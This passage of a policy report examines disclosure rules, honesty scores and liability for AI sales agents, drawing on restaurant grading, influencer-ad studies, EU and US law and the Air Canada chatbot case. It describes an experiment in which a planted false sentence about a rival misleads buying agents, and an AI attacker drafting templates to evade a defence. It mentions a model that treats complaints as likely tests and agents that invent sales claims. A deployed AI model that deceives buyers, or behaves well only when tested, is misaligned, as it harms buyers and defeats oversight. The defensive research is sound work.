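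### The disputed health effect

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used hospital records from 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used records from 1995 to 1999. The longer record revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which struck the south of the state and peaked around 1994. Investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Illness was therefore already falling across Southern California when Los Angeles introduced its grade cards. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

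Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. It produced an "effect" about as large as the one for Los Angeles. They also found that the method wrongly assumed that food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when food-borne illnesses were falling and the other disorders were rising. After they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the effect disappeared.

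In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles had declined relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the decline was not significantly different from that in the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) considered this unlikely because southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and illness fell just as fast in the other counties in the first months of 1998, before inspectors had reached many Los Angeles restaurants.

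Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those findings stand. There is also some evidence of real improvement that does not depend on hospital data. Jin and Leslie found that deductions for faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or too few washbasins, fell by 19%. An inspector cannot easily overlook a missing washbasin, because the next inspector would notice it. Restaurants therefore probably did improve, but there is no good evidence either way on whether fewer people became ill as a result. Los Angeles recorded only 309 to 431 of these hospital admissions a year, and in an earlier summary Ho and colleagues noted that the sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect.

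### Advertisers who label themselves

Influencers comply much less often. In early 2024 the European Commission and national authorities published the results of a check of 576 influencers on the main social media platforms. According to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely disclose commercial content*, 97% of them posted commercial content, but only 20% consistently labelled it as advertising. Some 38% did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership", and many of them instead wrote "collaboration" or thanked the brand. The authorities marked 358 influencers for further investigation. The influencers checked were not a representative sample of the industry, according to Umweltbundesamt, the German agency that took part.

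Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, estimated that 96% of sponsored posts on Twitter carried no label. They studied more than 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. No list of hidden advertisements exists, so they trained software to recognise the language of labelled ones, such as "use code" and "limited edition", and looked for similar language in unlabelled posts. This assumes that influencers write both kinds in the same way. If hidden advertisements sound more natural, the software would miss some of them and the true share would be higher. A version designed to underestimate this share gave 82%.

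The share of hidden advertisements fell only slightly over those years, although the FTC issued clearer rules. Ershov and colleagues explain that the FTC learns of most violations from complaints, which tend to be about famous people. By early 2025 it had fined no influencers and only one brand, for $1 million. A less famous influencer could therefore expect almost no penalty, however much they gained from hiding a payment.

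Even mild enforcement can have some effect. *Regulatory warnings and endorsement disclosures on social media* examined nearly 150,000 Instagram posts from before and after the FTC sent notices to certain influencers. It reports that labelling increased among those who received a notice and among others in the FTC's jurisdiction who did not. The warned influencers then received fewer likes and comments, which gives others a reason to avoid labels. But *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024), which covers several countries, found that sponsored posts were less popular on average whether or not they carried a proper label. If so, influencers may lose less by labelling than they fear.

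### When labels make hidden advertising more attractive

Germany tightened its rules in October 2016, when its media authorities made clear that existing disclosure requirements applied to social media. Legal cases and fines followed in 2017. Spain had no comparable rules at the time. Ershov and Mitchell (2025), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, compared Instagram influencers in the two countries before and after the change. They found that German influencers labelled far more of their advertisements but also posted 12% more sponsored content, and that hidden advertisements made up a larger share of what followers saw.

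Their explanation is that labels change how people read unlabelled posts. If followers never see labels, they may suspect every enthusiastic post about a shampoo. If they often see "#ad", they are more likely to take an unlabelled post as sincere, so a hidden advertisement becomes more valuable. In a working-paper version (2021), Ershov and Mitchell found that hidden advertisements gained likes relative to genuine posts after the German change. Overall, German influencers received fewer likes and comments, which suggests that followers disliked the extra advertising. These results also rely on software to identify hidden advertisements, and something else may have changed in Germany but not in Spain.

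This problem could be worse with selling agents. Suppose shopping assistants had to say when a seller had paid for a recommendation, and half complied. Buyers might then trust the other half more than they would without the rule. Such a rule needs a way to find agents that leave out the label, even though they may talk to each buyer in private.

### Why silence should count as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, in theory, sellers may reveal their quality without a rule requiring it if buyers treat silence as bad news. Suppose restaurants have hygiene ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can prove their rating at no cost.

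1. If every restaurant is silent, diners expect an average rating of 3. Restaurants rated 4 or 5 gain by showing their rating.
2. Diners now know that a silent restaurant has a rating of 1, 2 or 3, so they expect a 2. Restaurants rated 3 gain by showing theirs.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, or 1.5 on average, so restaurants rated 2 also show theirs.
4. Only restaurants rated 1 have nothing to gain, and diners know exactly what their silence means.

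Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on buyers making the right inference at each step. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game that closely matches the example. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate.

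Players revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones. They benefited from this because guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and, on average, guessed too high when the other player said nothing. Repeated feedback on the true numbers made guessers more sceptical. Diners rarely get such feedback, since a bad kitchen does not make every customer ill, and buyers of credence attributes such as "organic" may never get any.

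Real restaurants do not follow the theory closely either. Before 1998, Los Angeles restaurants could have displayed their inspection scores in the window, but according to Jin and Leslie, none did. Some cities in the county at first let each restaurant decide whether to display the new grade card. In those cities, revenue changed by about as much at restaurants with a B or a C as at those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners who saw no card assumed an inspector had not yet visited.

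When Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to receive a letter grade, some of the cleanest declined. According to *Incomplete Disclosure*, the weaker A restaurants and the stronger B restaurants were more eager to show a grade because it set them apart from worse competitors. The top restaurants may have felt that they did not need to prove anything. Diners who assumed that every restaurant without a grade was dirty would therefore have avoided some of the cleanest ones.

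A deployer could program a buying agent to assume the worst about any seller that does not disclose. This would correct the laboratory players' mistake, but in a market like Maricopa's the agent would reject some excellent sellers. This approach works better if disclosure is compulsory, because honest sellers then have no reason to stay silent.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Readers of a sponsored-post label learn that the speaker has a reason to mislead them, but not how misleading the post is. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) why such disclosure can backfire. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they could see only from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. The researchers paid some advisers when the participants' estimates were accurate and others when they were high. Advisers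 paid for high estimates suggested even higher figures when the researchers disclosed this conflict of interest. The participants discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough, and their estimates were worse than those of participants who weren't told about the conflict.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations for why advisers might exaggerate more when listeners have been warned. Advisers may want to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, and they may feel freer to exaggerate because of the warning. It is unclear whether the second explanation would apply to a language model, but the first could arise without feelings. If buyers start to discount a labelled agent's praise by 5%, a deployer that trains the agent on sales may end up with one that exaggerates by 10%.

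Later work found that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. When advisers had to disclose it, more of them turned it down and gave better advice. Disclosure could have a similar effect on price-comparison agents, because their deployers can refuse commissions and advertise that they do. A shop's own sales agent cannot avoid the conflict, because it exists to sell the shop's goods. Telling buyers that it works for the shop may be worthwhile, but will not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

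### What the grades had that the labels lacked

The restaurant cards met several conditions that the labels did not.

| Condition | Restaurant grades | Sponsored-post labels | AI selling agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the seller measures quality | County inspectors do | The influencer decides what to label | An independent tester could |
| Everyone uses one format | A standard card | "Collaboration", "partnership", thanks to the brand | A regulator or marketplace could set one |
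| Buyers see it as they choose | The card is in the window | Only 34% of influencers made it immediately visible | Easy on a marketplace, harder in a private chat |
| Buyers can see when it is missing | The window is empty | A hidden advertisement looks like any other post | A marketplace could show "not tested" |

Two cases cannot establish which condition matters most. Restaurants also have fixed addresses, and inspectors can close the worst of them, which may explain much of the difference in compliance. But some separate evidence supports two of the conditions. In the Los Angeles cities where display was optional, scores still rose by 3.25 points, so a standard, trustworthy card may produce much of the improvement even when display is voluntary. Jin and Leslie caution that these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

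The evidence on visibility comes from *Digitizing Disclosure*, which studied what happened when the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to earn another. The warning was based on the same inspections as the score, so presentation alone made a difference.

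### A published honesty score

An honesty score for selling agents could meet all the conditions in the table. A tester would pose as a buyer and hold, say, 1,000 conversations with the heater company's agent about products whose specifications and test results the tester already had. The tester would publish the share of conversations that contained a false or unsupported claim, and a marketplace would show this figure beside the agent's listings. A label identifying the speaker as an AI would not show buyers how often it makes false claims.

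Such scores would probably reveal useful differences, since in the customer-service tests described earlier, some models almost never lied and another often did. Those tests compared models, but the marketplace experiment by Yang and colleagues showed that the deployer's instructions can also change how much an agent makes up. A tester would therefore have to score each agent as deployed, with its instructions and its access to company records.

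Checking every claim an agent makes costs more as it talks to more people, but scoring it on 1,000 test conversations costs the same whether it has 10,000 real ones a day or a million. Los Angeles inspectors returned about twice a year, but these tests could run every night, which could cut the time it takes to detect a common falsehood to about a day.

Testing could still miss rare falsehoods, as it could when inspectors sampled the heater pitches, so an agent with a perfect score might mislead some buyers every day. A score also describes an agent's average conduct, so a buyer cannot use it to determine whether a particular claim is true. For credence attributes, such as whether cotton is organic, the tester would need the supplier's records or a laboratory test to check the agent's answer.

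### How sellers could game the score

The most obvious way to earn an undeserved score is to behave well only during tests. Kitchen staff can wash their hands more carefully while an inspector is watching, and Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that complaints in its simulated vending business were test questions. A deployer could also submit a cautious agent for testing and then use a more aggressive one with customers. The tester would therefore have to use the same public channel as ordinary customers, imitate their questions, and give no warning. It could also compare the test conversations with a random sample of the agent's real ones. A change of model or instructions should suspend the score until the tester has retested the agent.

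Letter grades could also cause scores to cluster at a cutoff, as Los Angeles restaurant scores did at exactly 90, one point above a B. Publishing the error rate itself would remove the cutoff. Diners may find a letter easier to read, but a buying agent can easily compare 1.8% with 2.1%.

The tester may also become lenient, particularly if the deployer pays and can choose another tester next year. Public inspectors can be lenient too. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego, and so much variation between inspectors in New York that a grade was an unreliable guide to hygiene. Assigning testers at random and paying them from a common fund would make it harder to shop for a lenient one. Repeat visits by a second tester would expose inconsistent scoring, and Los Angeles used random follow-up inspections to discourage bribery.

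Deployers should not be able to retake the test until they pass by luck. An agent with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A marketplace could adopt the county's simple limit of one paid re-inspection a year, or it could publish the average of all attempts.

If the score counts only false statements, an agent can get a perfect result by answering every question about running costs with "it depends on your home." If the tests cover only prices and specifications, a deployer can let its agent exaggerate about comfort or health. The tester would need to vary the subjects without notice and publish how often the agent gave a useful answer, so that buyers could tell a truthful agent from an evasive one.

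## Rules that make AI agents say who they are

Some laws already require AI agents to disclose that they are machines, which is far less than an honesty score would reveal. These laws mostly don't cover buyers that are also machines.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. This is usually the developer, but a shop that commissions a sales agent under its own brand would also count. The European Commission's FAQ page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction. Fines can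 reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act replaced only one paragraph of Article 50, the one on codes of practice. Systems already on the market had an extension until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content in a form that software can recognise, but the extension did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

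The duty has two exceptions. A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crimes are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) adds that an employee may use AI to draft replies without telling customers, as long as the employee properly reviews and sends them. A company cannot avoid the notice merely by giving staff the option to step in.

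Under the guidelines, agents that book, negotiate or buy must also disclose whom they are acting for, as well as the fact that they are artificial. Article 50 itself mentions only the disclosure that they are artificial, so a court might not enforce the extra requirement. But for someone negotiating with an agent, knowing whom it represents is probably more useful, because that is the party they can hold to the deal.

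Article 50 protects any human being, including an employee who buys on behalf of a company. It does not cover exchanges between AI systems if nobody intends the output to reach a person. Suppose a household's buying agent asks the heater company's selling agent for a quote. If the quote is meant only for the buying agent, the selling agent need not identify itself. Under the guidelines, the buying agent should identify itself to its own user at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output. That would remind the householder that an AI system is doing the buying, but it does not clearly require the agent to reveal that an AI system also wrote the quote.

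### Three American state laws

Maine's law is the closest to Article 50. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. A breach is an unfair trade practice. The law doesn't specify when or how often the notice must appear, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* on the law firm blog Wiley Connect.

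In Utah, a supplier usually has to disclose that it is using AI only if the customer asks, and the Utah Legislature requires the question to be "clear and unambiguous". According to Wiley Connect, in higher-risk conversations about financial, legal or health services, the supplier must disclose the AI prominently without being asked.

California's law is the hardest to break by accident. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if a seller intends to mislead someone about the bot's identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. A bot that poses as a human but accurately describes the heaters it sells might therefore be legal. A seller that discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

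| Law | Whom it protects | When the seller must disclose | Does it cover a message from one agent to another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Any human being | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | No, if nobody intends the output to reach a person |
| Maine | Consumers | If a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human | Probably not |
| Utah | Individuals in consumer transactions | When the individual clearly asks | Probably not |
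| California | People and companies | No general duty, but hiding a bot in order to deceive is illegal | Possibly |

California's entry is "possibly" because *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a "person" to include companies, so a message to a company's purchasing agent might count as a message to the company. But the law covers only public-facing websites and apps, which may exclude a private connection between two firms' systems. It would also be hard to show that a seller meant to pass its bot off as human if it expected only software to read the message.

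The Utah rule has a similar gap. The statute requires a seller to answer when "the individual" asks whether it is an AI. If a consumer sets a buying agent to ask every seller this question, a court would have to decide whether the agent's question counts as the individual's.

### What disclosure costs a seller

A field experiment suggests why sellers might prefer not to disclose that they use chatbots. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified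 itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and ended the calls sooner. They rated the same chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller when the disclosure came later, but Article 50 requires it at the first interaction.

The effect may be weaker today. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and even then customers with previous experience of AI reacted less strongly. Unsolicited sales calls are also an extreme case, because people are already looking for a reason to hang up, unlike customers who open a shop's chat window to ask a question. More recently, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) found that about 1,600 Americans were just as persuaded by political messages when a label attributed the text to AI. Reading a policy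 argument is different from buying a loan over the telephone, so this does not show that the sales penalty has disappeared.

If disclosure still reduces sales by anywhere near 80%, a seller that hides its chatbot makes almost five times as many sales as an otherwise identical rival that discloses. Suppose an undisclosed agent makes 10,000 calls a day and sells to 5% of customers, at a profit of €20 per sale. Disclosure would reduce its 500 daily sales to about 100, so hiding earns the seller an extra €8,000 a day, or €2.9 million a year. If the authorities take a year to notice, a €15 million fine deters the seller only when the chance of being caught is at least about 20%.

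That chance could be much higher than it is for hidden paid posts. A company normally includes the notice in every call or in none, so an inspector might need only one test call to find it missing. Proving that a convincing voice belongs to a machine is harder, but the company's call logs and payroll would usually show whether a person made the call.

However, the notice cannot help buyers tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. An agent that describes its heaters accurately and one that invents savings would lose equally many customers by identifying themselves. A seller that has lost customers this way may even have more reason to exaggerate to win back sales.

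### The constitutional limits in the United States

American sellers could challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate what a business says. The Supreme Court set out a fairly lenient test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A state may make advertisers give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they offer if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. The lawyer in that case had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

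The Supreme Court later limited that leniency in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres state in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. The court found that California had offered only a hypothetical justification. It also objected that the notice, required in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a centre's own message.

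A law requiring the sentence "You are talking to an AI" would probably survive a legal challenge because the sentence is short and factual. A company could cite the 79.7% fall in purchases as evidence of an undue burden. The state could reply that the same fall shows how much customers care whether they are talking to an AI, and therefore how much they are misled when a seller hides it. Maine's law has the further advantage of applying only where a reasonable consumer might be deceived.

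A compulsory honesty score would be easier to challenge. A company could dispute how the tester chose the questions or counted the errors, and argue that the result was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. A marketplace that published scores voluntarily would largely avoid this problem, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies.

### Senator Warner's registry

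In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed rules that go well beyond requiring a notice. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. On 30 June the proposal was still a discussion draft, which a senator circulates for comment before introducing a bill.

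A duty of loyalty would help if a buying agent steered its user towards shops that paid the agent's developer. It would do little about deception by a shop's selling agent, which already serves its client by selling heaters. A loyal buying agent could also rely on a seller's false claim and buy the wrong heater.

A registry could make it harder for a deceptive seller to abandon a damaged identity and return under a new one, as sellers did in the *Agent Bazaar* simulation. Like an author's label or a digital signature, it would establish who is speaking. A recent experiment tested whether knowing this also helps a buying agent judge the speaker's claims.

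### When the buyer is a machine

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked buying agents to choose between two software packages, which are ready-made components that programmers add to their programs. The agents saw facts from the package catalogue, such as the date of the latest release, and a description written by each package's publisher. In the main test, one description contained one false sentence about the rival package, for example that its makers had stopped developing it. The catalogue's facts favoured the rival. The researchers prepared 24 pairs of packages, each in three versions that differed in how strongly the facts favoured the honest rival.

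Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the package with the false sentence in all 72 cases, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in 59. In a slightly larger set of trials without the false sentence, neither agent chose that package. The sentence contained no instructions or hidden text, so security software that looks for attempts to hijack an agent had nothing to detect.

The researchers then tried several ways of telling Gemini who was speaking or how far to trust the text. They also tested each change on genuine package descriptions to see how often it changed Gemini's choice.

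| Change | Cases in which the false sentence still worked | Honest choices altered |
|---|---|---|
| Label each description with its publisher's name | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Add a warning that nobody has checked the descriptions | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Keep the suspect sentence, with a note that it must not decide the choice | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Remove the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Remove all descriptions | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

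Labelling the author had no effect. The agent often repeated the label, noting that one package's documentation described the other package as retired, but then treated the retirement as a fact. A human shopper would probably be more suspicious after learning that a competitor had written the sentence.

The note attached to the suspect sentence worked much better, but the false sentence still swayed the agent in three cases. In each, the agent mistook the note for an official warning about the honest package. A disclaimer that reads as a statement from the marketplace can therefore make a rival's accusation more credible.

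A valid digital signature also gave little protection. The false sentence still worked in 69 of 72 cases, and in half of the replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. A signature can prove only that a publisher released a package, so it doesn't verify what the publisher wrote about another publisher's package.

None of these labels identified the text as AI-written, so the experiment does not directly test a notice like the one in Article 50. Such a notice would probably help less, since the agent ignored the more relevant fact that the writer was a competitor.

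The false sentence also worked better when the buyer had nothing to check it against. When Louck and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to choose shop products by their displayed star ratings, a false sentence disputing what a rating meant changed only 4 of 59 choices. In shopping scenarios from their earlier work, the seller's claim that the rival product had been discontinued changed 39 of the same agent's 75 choices. The agent could see the star ratings, but nothing in the listing showed whether a product had been discontinued.

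### Checking who may speak about a rival

As a remedy, Louck and colleagues propose asking whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim, which they call having "standing". A publisher may describe its own package but may not announce that a competitor's package is dead, even if that is true.

The check represents each claim by its speaker s, its subject u and the kind of statement p. A(p) is the set of parties that the marketplace has authorised to make statements of that kind about others. The claim passes if

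**s = u, or s is in A(p)**

In the heater market, a company may say "our heater weighs four kilograms" because the claim is about its own product. It may say "our rival has stopped making spare parts" only if the marketplace has authorised it to make that kind of announcement. A safety regulator authorised to announce recalls could say that any company's heater was dangerous.

The check works in four steps:

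1. The marketplace supplies the identity of the seller behind each description.
2. A language model reads the description and identifies any claim about another product on offer.
3. Ordinary software looks up whether the seller is entitled to make that claim.
4. If not, the software removes the sentence before the buying agent chooses.

The check can run on every purchase because nobody has to find out whether the claim is true. It added one model call per decision, costing $0.000035, or about $35 per million decisions.

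The check flagged all 72 descriptions with false sentences, but this was an easy test because the researchers had written every one of those sentences about a competitor, which is what the check looks for. On genuine descriptions, a more informative test, it flagged 6 of 645 pairs (0.9%). Of the five software packages flagged, three did make claims about a rival, such as "runs faster", and the check had matched names incorrectly for the other two. Removing the suspect sentence from flagged descriptions stopped 130 of the 131 false sentences that had worked on the two agents and changed none of 348 honest choices.

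The researchers also showed an AI attacker how the check worked and had it write 30 templates for getting past it. Most of them got past the check, but the 29 that the researchers went on to test changed only 6 of 348 choices, because the vague wording that let them pass usually also made them unpersuasive.

Individual verdicts were less reliable than these totals suggest. A second language model flagged about the same share of genuine descriptions, but the two models agreed on only two of the eight that either had flagged. Whether a seller keeps a sentence may therefore depend on which model the marketplace uses. The removals were also large. When the software removed something, on average only 28% to 42% of the description was left.

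### Thirteen more agents

Louck and colleagues repeated the test with 13 other agents. The false sentence worked in 426 of 840 cases, or 50.7%. It worked on Mistral Nemo in 63 of 72 attempts and on GPT-5.5 in none of 24. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. In a separate test in which the agent had to order the installation of a package, false sentences again never worked on GPT-5.5 in 72 attempts, but they worked on Claude Opus 5 in 43. The 13 did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Sol, which may do better or worse.

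In 44 of the 426 cases, the agent still chose the wrong package after the researchers removed the suspect sentence. They had predicted this for at most one of the 13 agents, but it happened with seven. Some of these failures had nothing to do with that sentence. In 28 of the 426 cases, the agent still chose the wrong package after the researchers deleted the entire description, mostly because one model kept mistaking the earlier of two dates for the later one.

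### What the check lets through

The largest gap in the check on standing is that it lets a seller say anything about its own product. In the case that got past the check, a second sentence praising the seller's own package was enough to win the choice. Most product claims in the earlier experiments were of this kind, including the invented features in marketplace listings and the exaggerated sales messages in *Moloch's Bargain*. A check on standing would have stopped almost none of them. It also misses text that tries to change how the agent chooses, such as a statement that experts always prefer the newest brand, because such text is not about any particular product.

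The check also removes true statements. A small company with a better heater may need to compare it with the market leader's, and a programmer may have found a real security flaw in a rival's package. The law lets competitors make accurate comparisons and rivals sue over false ones. A marketplace that deleted every comparison would favour established brands. It could instead authorise independent testing laboratories to publish comparisons, but it would have to decide which laboratories to trust, and a new product might wait months for a test.

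That may be a reasonable tradeoff for claims about rivals. A buying agent has no good way to check during a purchase whether a seller's rival has stopped making spare parts, and the rival can announce that itself.

### The agent as a reasonable consumer

When a claim is plainly false, the FTC's reasonable-consumer test may apply in much the same way whether a machine or a person reads it. If a seller falsely says that a rival's heater has been discontinued, the claim would mislead a person too, and the householder whose agent relied on it has still bought the wrong heater.

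Deception is harder to define when material misleads AI agents but not people. A standard based on what a human would see on the same page would not cover the altered product photographs that Busch describes, because people cannot see the changes. It would also be the wrong test for ordinary sentences if, as seems likely, people discount a competitor's accusation that an agent accepts.

The FTC's rule for claims aimed at a particular group could avoid this problem, since a seller that writes descriptions for buying agents is arguably aiming at the people who use them to shop. The question would then be whether the claim is likely to mislead those people through a reasonably competent agent.

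Investigators could test whether a disputed sentence changes what buying agents choose by giving widely used agents the same product page with and without it, and counting how often the choice changes. This would be cheaper and easier to repeat than the surveys that deception cases already use to find out how people understand an advertisement. A sentence that changed half of the choices, as in the test of 13 agents, would easily meet the FTC's threshold of a significant minority.

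Someone would still have to decide which agents count as reasonable. Using GPT-5.5 as the benchmark would leave people with weaker agents unprotected, because it never fell for the false sentence. If the benchmark were instead the most gullible agent on the market, sellers would have to answer for mistakes as basic as misreading a date. A sensible compromise would be to weight each agent by how many people shop with it, since a claim that fools an agent used for a fifth of purchases harms many buyers even if better agents exist.

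The agent's instructions also affect the result. When Louck and colleagues told Gemini exactly which catalogue facts to decide by, the false sentence worked in 45 of 72 cases instead of all 72. Investigators would therefore need to test with the kind of request shoppers make, and with the agent versions in use when the claim appeared. Sellers could run the same test before publishing a description, either to check that agents understand it correctly or, if they are dishonest, to find the false sentence that sells the most.

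## Air Canada's chatbot and the liability of companies for their agents

Some false claims will get past any check, and liability rules determine who pays when they do. An early ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot concerned a discount on plane tickets.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months emailing the airline without success. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could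 update the chatbot.

Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims body in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. It said something untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It did so negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
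5. The customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

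The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. On that basis, Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Rivers did not discuss how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline supplied no information about it. A company that provided test results and error rates might have made negligence much harder to prove.

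Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the case leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected it. Moffatt had better evidence, including a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer who had not saved the conversation would have depended on the company's records.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and a C$125 fee, for a total of C$812.02. It made two mistakes adding up the fares, and by its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88. The decision came 15 months after the chatbot's answer.

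### What the decision binds

The order required Air Canada to pay Moffatt, who could enforce it through the Provincial Court. It did not require the airline to look for other customers who had received the same answer.

The ruling does not bind later cases either. In other disputes, Civil Resolution Tribunal members have described the tribunal's earlier decisions as persuasive but not binding. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an academic law mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, but expected many similar cases to follow.

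The reasoning could still persuade other courts because it applies an ordinary rule about careless statements and does not depend on a theory of what a chatbot is. But another court could decide differently if the company proved it had been careful.

### The deployer

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the American FTC, took a similar view of companies that use agents when he spoke at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for a privacy professionals' association, Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people in order to escape responsibility.

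The comparison works best when an agent does what its deployer asked. It is less helpful when a deployer asks for sales and the agent invents a warranty, since the deployer can say it never asked for one. As with unproven claims, the FTC could still order the deployer to stop, but it might be unable to get refunds for a first offence.

Ferguson made these remarks after a series of security incidents involving AI agents, and they were not a formal rule about sales claims. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need records of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do, and what limits applied. A sales agent's instructions would be especially important, because a log showing that a manager told the agent to avoid refunds "by any means" would help to prove fault even if nobody had mentioned lying.

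*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts warn American law may not cover agents that go rogue. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, raised this problem with hacking law at a Senate hearing. The main federal hacking statute requires a person to gain access intentionally, which is hard to show if an agent broke into a computer without anyone asking it to. Deceptive selling is an easier case for the authorities because the FTC's test does not require intent.

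### The developer

A developer might never speak to the buyer, so American enforcers have used a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities" to reach companies that supply others with the means to deceive. It goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers did not, and the court held the manufacturer responsible.

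In September 2024 the FTC tried to apply the doctrine to Rytr, a company that sold more than 40 AI writing tools. One of them wrote customer reviews from a few keywords or a product title, and a subscriber could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. The FTC alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so the reviews would almost certainly be false. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews.

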